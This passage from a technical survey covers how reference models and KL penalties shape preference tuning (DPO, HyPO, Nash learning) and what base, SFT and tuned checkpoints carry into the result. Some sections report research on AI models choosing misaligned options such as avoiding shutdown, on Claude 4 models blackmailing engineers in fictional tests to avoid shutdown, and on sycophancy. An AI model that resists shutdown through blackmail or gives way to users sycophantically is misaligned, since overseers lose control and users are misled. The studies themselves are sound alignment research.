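Xiao and colleagues motivate their goal with a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. Whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80 matters a great deal to the chain. If it uses a language model to stand in for its customers, a model that always names the majority's favourite is useless. Matching the spread of opinion seems clearly right for that purpose.

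The goal of matching human judgments applies only to questions with no single correct answer. On a factual question that 30% of raters get wrong, a model that matched the raters would be wrong 30% of the time.

Even on matters of taste, a 70 to 30 split can arise because 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or because everyone slightly prefers A but picks it in only 70% of comparisons, since the difference is hard to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats these cases identically. In the second case, a language model that matches the split gives everyone the worse answer 30% of the time, and no minority benefits.

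Matching also serves people poorly in the first case if the model can't tell who is asking. Suppose 70% of users want A and 30% want B, and the model gives A to a random 70% of them and B to the rest. Then 58% of users get what they want (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always giving A would satisfy 70%. A model that asked the user, or set out both options, might do better than either. The argument for matching is strongest when one user reads many answers to learn what people think, or when a model's answers shape public debate and a uniform answer would crowd out a minority view.

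The entropy objective also counts each wording of an opinion separately, so an opinion with ten equally popular wordings gets ten times the probability of an opinion with one. The standard objective avoids this problem by weighting each wording by how often the reference produces it, but the opinions then start with whatever weights the reference gives them.

Copying the raters' percentages is a doubtful goal, so distance from those percentages is a poor general measure of the harm a reference does. But doubts about copying the raters' 70% don't make the reference's 20% a better guide to the question.

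### The same conflict inside DPO

Besides sharing this ideal solution, DPO has a difficulty of its own, which concerns how training gets there. On each pair, the DPO loss pushes the policy's margin upward with a strength proportional to

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_{\pi} - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The policy normally starts training as a copy of the reference, so the two margins are equal and every pair has a weight of one half, even pairs where the reference assigns a much higher probability to the rejected response. A pair's weight falls as the policy's margin rises above the reference margin.

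In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the consequence premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the reference margin is −3, so the reference gives the rejected answer about 20 times the probability of the preferred one. After training raises the policy's margin to −1, the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but the pair's weight has fallen to 0.119, less than a quarter of its starting value. A loss that ignored the reference would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

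Whether this is a fault depends on what the label represents. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer, the best policy at β = 1 has a margin of −3 + 0.85, or −2.15, and a policy with a margin of −1 has overshot. But most datasets record only one verdict per pair. The loss then has no minimum, and it keeps pushing the margin up, with decreasing force, until training stops. If the reference strongly favors the rejected answer, the policy may still favor it when training ends, however clear the raters' preference was.

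Chen and colleagues showed that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on it reaches $-\log \sigma(-\beta\, m_{\text{ref}})$. For a reference margin $m_{\text{ref}}$ of −3 at β = 1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 at the start to 0.05. They then trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly at the start. Most of the improvement in the loss came from pairs that were already ranked correctly, as the policy widened its margins on them.

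Among released models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records how several raters voted, four tuned models ranked 40% to 42% correctly. With perfect optimisation from the same references, their median accuracy across a range of β values would have been 93% to 99%, depending on the model. Most of the shortfall in these cases must therefore come from training that stops well short of the optimum, rather than from the reference's odds in the ideal solution.

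Length also complicates these figures. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and longer answers have lower total probabilities, so a model can misrank a pair and still write a good answer to the prompt. With probabilities averaged per token, the same four models score 53% or 54%, still barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, it rose together with the win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers, but only while the policy's weights stayed near their starting point. Further out, ranking accuracy on the fixed pairs kept rising while the win rate of the model's own answers fell.

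A better reference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins for three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Even the strongest version, which had already been preference-tuned with SimPO, gave the rejected answer the higher probability in roughly 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues didn't adjust for length, so some of those pairs probably reflect differences in answer length rather than real disagreements.

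Their remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference margin $m_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$. Training proceeds as in DPO when the reference agrees with the label, but when it disagrees, HyPO sets the margin to zero, as if the reference had no preference. In the example above, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.73.

The fairest test used the same SFT model as the starting point and reference for both methods, with identical settings. The policy ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly with HyPO, up from 55.9% with DPO. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges answers to everyday instructions, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a fuller version of HyPO that also uses the SimPO-tuned model as the reference and requires an extra margin on every pair. On the Llama models, this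 version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points on AlpacaEval, and removing the two additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points. So the changed term seems to account for about half of the gain.

That test used β = 0.01, which would make the weight in the worked example 0.495, almost unchanged from the start. To bring it down to 0.119, the policy's margin would have to exceed the reference's by 200 nats rather than 2. Margins can get that large on long answers, but for most pairs the signal probably fades much less than the example suggests. From the first step, HyPO also gives more weight to the pairs that the reference misranks, and this may explain as much of its success as the later fading does.

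When the label on a pair disagrees with the reference, HyPO treats the label as correct. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may amplify errors when labels are very noisy. DPO gives a pair like this less and less weight as the policy moves away from the reference, which offers some protection if the reference is right.

HyPO also changes what happens when raters are evenly divided. Suppose the reference margin between A and B is 3 in favour of A, and half the labels favour each answer. HyPO keeps the margin of 3 on pairs where A is preferred, but on pairs where B is preferred it changes the margin from −3 to 0. The total loss is then lowest when the policy's margin is 1.5 in favour of A. DPO would keep the reference's odds of 20 to 1, while HyPO would reduce them to about 4.5 to 1. This may be welcome if the reference's preference for A is an unwanted bias, but it also weakens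 defaults that nobody meant to change.

### Average satisfaction under a KL limit

A different standard is how well the tuned model serves its users on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a utility $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each answer $x$. A user who compares $x$ with $y$ picks $x$ with probability $\sigma(s\,(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $s$ is the sharpness of the user's choices. (The paper calls this β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) If a user would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $s$ is log 99, or about 4.6.

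The policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility achievable within that limit, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. This ratio is for the worst case over possible populations and references, so a distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility within the limit.

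No method can guarantee the highest average utility if each user supplies a single comparison, even with unlimited users, because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 18.7% of users get utility 1 from answer $a$ and 0 from any other answer, while the remaining 81.3% get 0 from $a$ and 0.1 from any other answer. At $s = 4.6$, the minority picks $a$ over another answer 99% of the time, and the majority picks the other answer 61% of the time. Overall, each comparison is split 50–50, so the data can't distinguish $a$ from the other answers. Yet the average utility of $a$ is 0.187, more than twice the 0.081 of any other answer.

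Gölz and colleagues prove that with many possible answers the best guarantee is

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.34 at $s$ = 4.6. Under a KL limit, RLHF can do far worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with $s$.

Their proof uses three answers. Here it is with numbers, taking $s$ = 5:

| | Majority (97%) | Minority (3%) | Average utility | Wins against c |
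|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Answer b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| Answer c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose c appears in the comparison data about 150 times as often as a or b, so that nearly all the evidence on a and b comes from comparisons with c. Both almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a minority is enthusiastic about it. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a is more than six times as good on average. When a and b are compared directly, a wins about 71% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the fit much.

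Without a reference, this mistake would be harmless, because c has the highest reward and RLHF would choose it. The mistake matters when the reference gives a and b nearly half the probability each and c almost nothing, and the policy can move at most log 2 (0.69 nats) from the reference. The policy can then put nearly all the probability on a or on b but can't give c any noticeable share, so RLHF chooses b. At $s$ = 10, the same construction can make the chosen answer more than 600 times worse than the best one the policy can reach.

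In this example, the KL limit confines the policy to the two answers on which the reward model has the least useful evidence, even though a KL penalty is usually meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. This can happen only because the compared answers come from a very different distribution than the reference, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the two distributions match. The distributions do sometimes differ in real pipelines, as with the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 preference data, but the example is a worst case, and nobody has shown that the loss in ordinary training is nearly as large.

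Distortion also doesn't measure how much is lost to the KL limit itself, because it compares a method with the best policy within that limit. Here that policy scores about 0.19, while c would score 0.97. A method could have a perfect distortion of 1 and still serve users badly because the reference made the best answer unreachable.

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) does achieve the best possible guarantee. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates how often people prefer the first. It then looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other allowed policy. Such a policy played against itself is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching strategies alone. In the three-answer example, every allowed policy produces almost only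 a and b, so the result depends on which of those two people prefer more often, and Nash learning picks a.

The general proof is short. Each user's chance of picking $x$ over $y$ is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{4}\,u(x) - \big(\sigma(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,u(y)$$

We average this over all users, with $x$ drawn from the Nash policy and $y$ from the best policy within the limit. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so its average utility can't be lower than the best policy's by more than a factor of $\frac{s}{4} / (\sigma(s) - \frac{1}{2})$, which is the bound above. The argument assumes that the preference model gives the true win rate for every pair of answers. A real preference model has to estimate win rates for pairs that nobody compared, and those estimates can be wrong, just as a reward model's can.

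Munos and colleagues also argue that their method reflects diversity better. They imagine three types of rater, each with one firm preference and no others. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second 1 to 3, and the third 3 to 2. With equal numbers of each type, every answer beats one rival two thirds of the time and loses to the other two thirds of the time, and the Nash policy uses all three answers equally. If the first type is slightly rarer, say 31% of raters, maximising reward produces answer 1 every time. The Nash policy barely changes, with 34% each for answers 1 and 2 and 31% for answer 3.

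Much of this contrast comes from leaving the KL penalty out of RLHF. The fitted rewards in that example differ by only a few hundredths, so with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF would give the three answers about 40%, 27% and 33% of the time. Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities in general. With only two answers and a 70 to 30 split, the majority's answer wins most comparisons, so the Nash policy without a penalty always gives that answer. This result suits the goal of average satisfaction but is the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues want.

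In practice Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to Nash learning too, partly for the usual reason of staying where the learned model is accurate and partly because developers may want to stay near a policy known to be safe. With penalty weight τ, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the chance that people prefer $y$ to an answer drawn from the policy itself. The win rate has taken the place of the reward, and the reference's odds come through as before. With a 20% reference, raters split 70 to 30 and τ = 0.1, the majority's answer gets about 65%. At τ = 0.01 it gets practically everything.

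Munos and colleagues ran their experiments on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. The best version of their method trained the policy against a blend of itself and the reference, and it beat an RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons. A version trained only to beat the reference did so 94% of the time, but won 15% of comparisons against the same RLHF model. The researchers say they didn't set out to show that either their method or RLHF is superior, since the two rely on different learned models and they didn't tune the settings closely. The gap between their own two versions is harder to explain this way, because both used the same preference model and settings. It suggests that the reference is a poor choice as the only opponent in training.

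## What base, supervised and previously tuned models bring as references

A reference model influences the tuned model through the probabilities it gives to answers, and every stage of training changes those probabilities. Suppose 20% of a base model's answers to some question express a minority view, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cuts that to 1%. To become as common as the opposing view, the minority view needs a reward advantage of 1.4β if the base model is the reference, but 4.6β if the SFT model is.

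### The range of a base model

A base model's probabilities cover many kinds of text, along with the opinions, mistakes and rare knowledge of the people who wrote it.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. A score of 1 means that a model's probabilities over the options exactly match the distribution of a group's answers, and 0 means that the two are as far apart as possible. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal respondents. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with the conservative group and 0.71 with the liberal group, so it was closer to liberals than to conservatives but further than the base model from both. One reason is that it often put nearly all its probability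 on a single option (its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time), and no large group of people answers that uniformly.

A newer paper, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), tests three pairs of models, each with a base model and a tuned model from the same family. The models answered 59 Pew questions on economics in free text, as if they were survey participants. The average error was about 0.44 for the base models and 0.64 for the tuned ones. Two of the three tuned models did worse than the 0.58 error from assuming that opinion splits evenly over the four options. The base models showed differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans at about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them.

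When the researchers instead asked the models to estimate what percentage of people would pick each option, the tuned models generally did better. Tuning evidently preserved knowledge of what people think, even though the models' own answers had narrowed. For a reference model, the answers matter more, because the penalty uses their probabilities, not the model's estimates of public opinion.

Tuning can bring a model's answers closer to those of survey respondents. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training stages and found that post-training moved its answers closer to those in the World Values Survey, but further from those in two other collections, including the Pew questions.

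A base model isn't a neutral sample of the public either. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families. The pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Language models labelled the documents, and in a check on news articles they missed more left-leaning pieces than right-leaning ones, so the true ratio may be higher. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated strongly (0.88) with those of the models, including most of the base models. However, stances were very similar across the pretraining datasets, so the study had no contrasting text to test whether the data caused the models' stances.

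The choice of base model can also affect preference tuning through the reward model, which developers usually build from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and freedom. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama showed the same difference.

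Christian and colleagues also took the log-ratio of the two language models' probabilities for each word and weighted it by how likely the word was, to keep junk words from dominating. Among about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first for Llama and "Love" ranked second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The unweighted log-ratio, multiplied by β, is what changing the reference from Gemma to Llama would add to the reward.

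Reward models built on Llama and Gemma still differed after training on the same 77,000 preference comparisons, although the gap had narrowed. Roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset removed most of the gap, but models built on Qwen still differed from both. A developer who uses one family for both the reward model and the reference may therefore count that family's leanings twice. However, the evidence comes mainly from scores for single words, and scores for whole answers may depend less on the family.

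### Pretraining text about AI

Since preference tuning produces an assistant, a base model's predictions about what an AI would do matter especially. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They had generated training documents about AIs in similar situations for the scenarios drawn from articles, but not for those drawn from textbooks.

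| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the better test of whether the effect generalises. Adding good examples helped a lot there, but adding bad ones made no difference, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of them.

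All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary text. The model with added bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so a worse base model doesn't always produce a worse tuned model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

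These were small models choosing between two written options. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had no examples of a model using software tools. They think that in the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text.

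Two results support this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a base model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. After fairly generic chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the extra documents. Neither this experiment nor that of Tice and colleagues isolates the effect of a KL penalty. But a base model's predictions about how AIs behave are part of its probabilities, so a policy anchored to that model would have them as a default too.

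The label "base model" has also become less exact, because developers now often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), mid-training data often includes text in the form of instructions and answers. A recent base model may therefore behave in some ways like an assistant before post-training.

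Mid-training can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models a short moral story with a verdict written in as the model's own, then had the user disagree. Before mid-training, the user's disagreement made Olmo 3 7B 24 percentage points more likely to drop its verdict than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 steps of mid-training on data that included instructions, the difference was 59 points.

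### Who wrote the SFT model's examples

An SFT model copies its examples, and other language models now write many of them. Bhatia and colleagues used two datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model known for neutral answers that resemble refusals, while Alpaca is synthetic. Among the examples on the topics they studied, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Developers choose these datasets to make models follow instructions, but training on WildChat also passed on a neutrality that resulted from OpenAI's decisions about GPT-3.5.

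The political balance of the text can also change at this stage. In the SFT data for Olmo 3, Ceron and colleagues counted 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the model's main pretraining data. But political documents of either kind were rarer in the SFT data, so it isn't clear how much the higher ratio affects the model.

An SFT model also tends to give less varied answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3 has three lines of models that share one base model. The Think line learned from the reasoning of two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line used a wider set of sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly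 to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Base model's variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Kirk and colleagues had earlier found that RLHF reduces variety among answers to one prompt and across prompts. In the Think line, nearly all of the loss came before preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the breadth of the examples. That seems likely, but the Instruct model started supervised fine-tuning from the Think SFT model, so its 38% is what remained after a partial recovery, not a new loss.

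The tuned models often used a wider vocabulary than the base model, but their answers were more alike in meaning. Some of this loss of variety was useful, because a base model's variety includes its errors. On school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% of single attempts right and the final Think model got 93%. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. The tuned models' stories were also less varied, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The loss is harder to excuse on prompts about values and controversial subjects, where the Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety.

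A model can also learn more from examples than the behaviour they display. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a temptation to misbehave, and the rate of misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In another dataset, Claude drafted advice for users facing ethical dilemmas and then rewrote it to fit the constitution, which people at Anthropic wrote. Skipping the final rewrite raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%. An SFT model from a process like this follows the constitution as an earlier Claude model interpreted it.

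Habits can be difficult to remove during supervised fine-tuning. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports that Gemini models with only supervised fine-tuning show traits such as negative emotion and confusion about the date. The team also reports that filtering out the examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

### How far preference tuning moves an SFT model

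Ordinary training after SFT left most behaviour unchanged, both in the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues and in Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini models. To test whether preference tuning can change values when the training data favours a change, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it.

When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the preferred answers were opposed, PPO moved support by only 2 points, and DPO shifted the model partway without making opposition its main stance. The researchers attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But SimPO uses no reference model and still moved support less than DPO in the first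 case, so other parts of the algorithm matter too.

Huang and Cai tracked sycophancy in 30 lines of models across 741 checkpoints. In most lines it was present before any post-training, although people often blame preference tuning for it. Between the base model and the final one, the degree to which an opposing opinion swayed the model typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some lines and falling in others.

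Huang and Cai tested how well the questions on which an earlier checkpoint gives way under pressure predict those on which the final model does, beyond what the checkpoint's answers without pressure already predict. Their scores run from 0, where the earlier pattern adds nothing, to 1, where it predicts the final pattern perfectly. Olmo 3 7B never scored above 0.15 during pretraining. In the Think line the SFT model scored 0.89 and the DPO model 0.91, while in the Instruct line the scores were 0.53 and 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning therefore set nearly the whole pattern in the Think line and about half of it in the Instruct line. The patterns of models tuned from the same base also predicted one another poorly. Two SFT models can be equally sycophantic on average and still, as references, supply different default behavior on particular questions.

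It is roughly right that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values if the preference data contains little that bears on them. The subject of later training also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models that had learned compassion for animals during mid-training and found that further training on helpfulness weakened this compassion, while training on coding preserved it.

### Earlier tuned checkpoints

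A preference-tuned checkpoint has both the fixes its developer made and habits that nobody intended. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their documents and examples lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how one verbal habit spread through training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The main cause was a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them in 76% of the datasets OpenAI examined. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which outputs from one round of training become examples for the next.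 The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

Reused data carried the habit forward in that case. A penalty towards a checkpoint with the habit could also do so, at least until someone noticed the goblins and asked raters about them.

Narrowing can be harder to detect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday choices with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The models soon took the trained side by default, as intended. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, including on topics the training had left out. In the RLHF and DPO runs, this loss was greater when the pull towards the starting model was weaker.

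Refusals explained few of the failures. In most, the models could no longer tell which answer matched the side they had been asked to take. Fine-tuning them only to recognize the matching answer restored much of their ability to take the requested side and mostly left their default side unchanged. Dierking and colleagues point out that real post-training mixes many aims and is rarely this one-sided. But if a checkpoint has narrowed in this way and is used as the reference, it assigns low probabilities to answers for the other side, even when the prompt requests them.

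Rare solutions can also disappear. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared how many training questions a model solved during reinforcement learning with how many the starting model solved, using the same number of samples. The model in training eventually solved fewer. This loss may not matter on easier problems. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, every model, from the base model to the most heavily tuned, solved 94% to 97% of the school mathematics problems within 16 attempts.

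How much a tuned checkpoint has lost also depends on its training history. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety. The base model's pattern of sycophancy also predicted theirs much better than it predicted the patterns of models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. The RL-Zero models were no better than the base model at stories, which their rewards didn't cover.

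### Who approved the behaviour

Developers approve a base model's behaviour only indirectly, by choosing and filtering its text. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged 9% of the pretraining documents, and the rest were too many for anyone to read. Someone chose the examples for an SFT model and may have checked many of them, but the examples also reflect the unexamined choices of whoever trained the model that wrote them. An earlier tuned checkpoint has usually passed its developer's tests, and if it was released, millions of people may have used it. No other candidate gets as much scrutiny, but the approval is of the model as a whole, and the goblins still got through. Whether approval is a good reason to stay close to a model is a separate question.

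| Candidate | Source of its behaviour | Tends to keep | Tends to lose or lack | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Authors of web pages, books and code, including fiction about AI; often some instruction data | A wide spread of opinions and solutions, with errors and prejudices | Reliable answers and a steady manner as an assistant | Developers chose and filtered the text; nobody reviewed most of it |
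| SFT model | Contractors or other language models that wrote the examples | The examples' stances, tone and way of declining | Variety in meaning, especially when the examples have few sources | Developers chose the examples, and with them other developers' earlier decisions |
| Earlier tuned checkpoint | All of the above, plus raters, reward models and reused outputs | Previous safety repairs, and side effects such as verbal tics | Minority views, some rare solutions and sometimes the ability to take another side on request | The developer accepted the model as a whole after testing; few habits got separate review |

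## Experiments that change or combine references

An experiment that measures the effect of the reference model must change only the reference and keep the starting weights and preference data fixed.

### Stronger references for the same starting model

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied the reference model in DPO. They started from two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, built on Llama 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback, about 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. The reference was either the starting model or one of two stronger models, Mistral-Instruct (also built on Mistral 7B) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, where the score is roughly the percentage of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's,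 after a correction for length.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each DPO score is the best over five values of β. Using Mistral-Instruct as the reference improved the Mistral model considerably but left Tulu slightly worse than before DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained, for instance in architecture or pretraining data. That's plausible, but they tested only four combinations. Small differences in the table also mean little. If each comparison counts as a win or loss, a score between 10 and 20 on the benchmark's 804 prompts has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so using Llama-3-70B may have made no real difference to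 either model.

### Why the best β changed

When each model was its own reference, the Mistral model did best at β = 0.01 and Tulu at β = 0.02. The developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had both used 0.1. Lowering β to 0.005 reduced the Mistral model's score to 12.36 and made Tulu's output degenerate.

Changes to individual tokens may explain part of this. A small share of the vocabulary changed much more in probability than the rest, and a lower β made those changes more extreme. Among common tokens, the one that marks the end of an answer had the largest drop in probability, and the Mistral model's answers became 75% longer at β = 0.01. A penalty on whole answers doesn't prevent such changes, because it penalizes a change of 10 nats in one token (a factor of about 22,000) no more than a change of 0.1 nats in each of 100 tokens.

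In both cases where a stronger reference raised the score, the best β was 1.0. This is probably because DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy's margin rises above the reference's. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, a 3-nat rise in its margin at β = 1 cuts the weight from one half to less than 0.05, so training ends close to where it began and a lower β works better.

A policy that differs from its reference has different margins from the start. If the policy's margin on a pair is 20 nats below the reference's, then at β = 1 the pair gets almost full weight until the policy has nearly caught up. If the policy's margin is 20 nats above, the pair gets almost no weight. At β = 1, DPO therefore mostly trains the policy to separate the two answers at least as widely as the reference does. At β = 0.01, the weights in these two cases are 0.55 and 0.45, so the choice of reference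 hardly matters. Consistent with this, the Mistral model at β = 0.01 scored 17.18 with Mistral-Instruct as the reference, less than a point more than with itself as the reference.

### Learning from the reference

Mistral-Instruct scored 20.55 on the same benchmark, slightly more than the model that Liu and colleagues trained with it as the reference. The gain may therefore come from pulling the policy toward a better model, with the preference data adding little. Another of their tests also suggests this. They trained the original SFT model again, using the Mistral model's best DPO checkpoint, which scored 16.24, as the reference. The best result was 16.75, again at β = 1. In both cases the policy scored within about half a point of its reference.

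Llama-3-70B scored 34.40, and both policies that used it as a reference scored far lower. A better reference evidently isn't enough if the smaller model can't follow it, or if the preference pairs don't show what makes it better.

*sDPO* (2024) describes a similar comparison with two other SFT models built on Mistral. The best reference was a 7B model already trained with DPO, which did better than both the SFT model itself and a much stronger 70B model. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) treats this kind of transfer as a benefit. It calls the reference a teacher and recommends either a larger model or one of the same size already trained with DPO on the same data.

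A developer who only wants better answers can reasonably get them from a reference other than the starting model. But instead of preserving what the starting model already does, the penalty then brings in the other model's behaviors, including any that nobody checked.

Much of DPO's benefit doesn't depend on a good reference. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference's probability for an answer given the prompt with the SFT model's probability for the same text without the prompt. The Mistral model still improved from 7.57 to 13.63, about 70% of the gain it made with the ordinary reference. Information about which strings of words are common seems to have been enough for most of the improvement.

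### Seven references for one small model

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) go further in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* and argue that the choice of reference hardly matters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO seven times, each time with a different reference, from the model itself up to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-Medium. They used UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They measured how often the trained policy gave the preferred answer in a held-out pair the higher probability per token.

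Six of the seven references gave similar results, and Phi-3-Medium, the largest, gave the worst. How well a reference ranked the pairs was a poor predictor of how well the policy ranked them after training, with a correlation of 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 (standard error 0.31) on UltraFeedback. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference is mainly a check on grammar and coherence, and they compare it to ridge regression, which pulls every coefficient toward zero. Statisticians use ridge regression to keep the coefficients from becoming too large, not because they believe the coefficients are zero.

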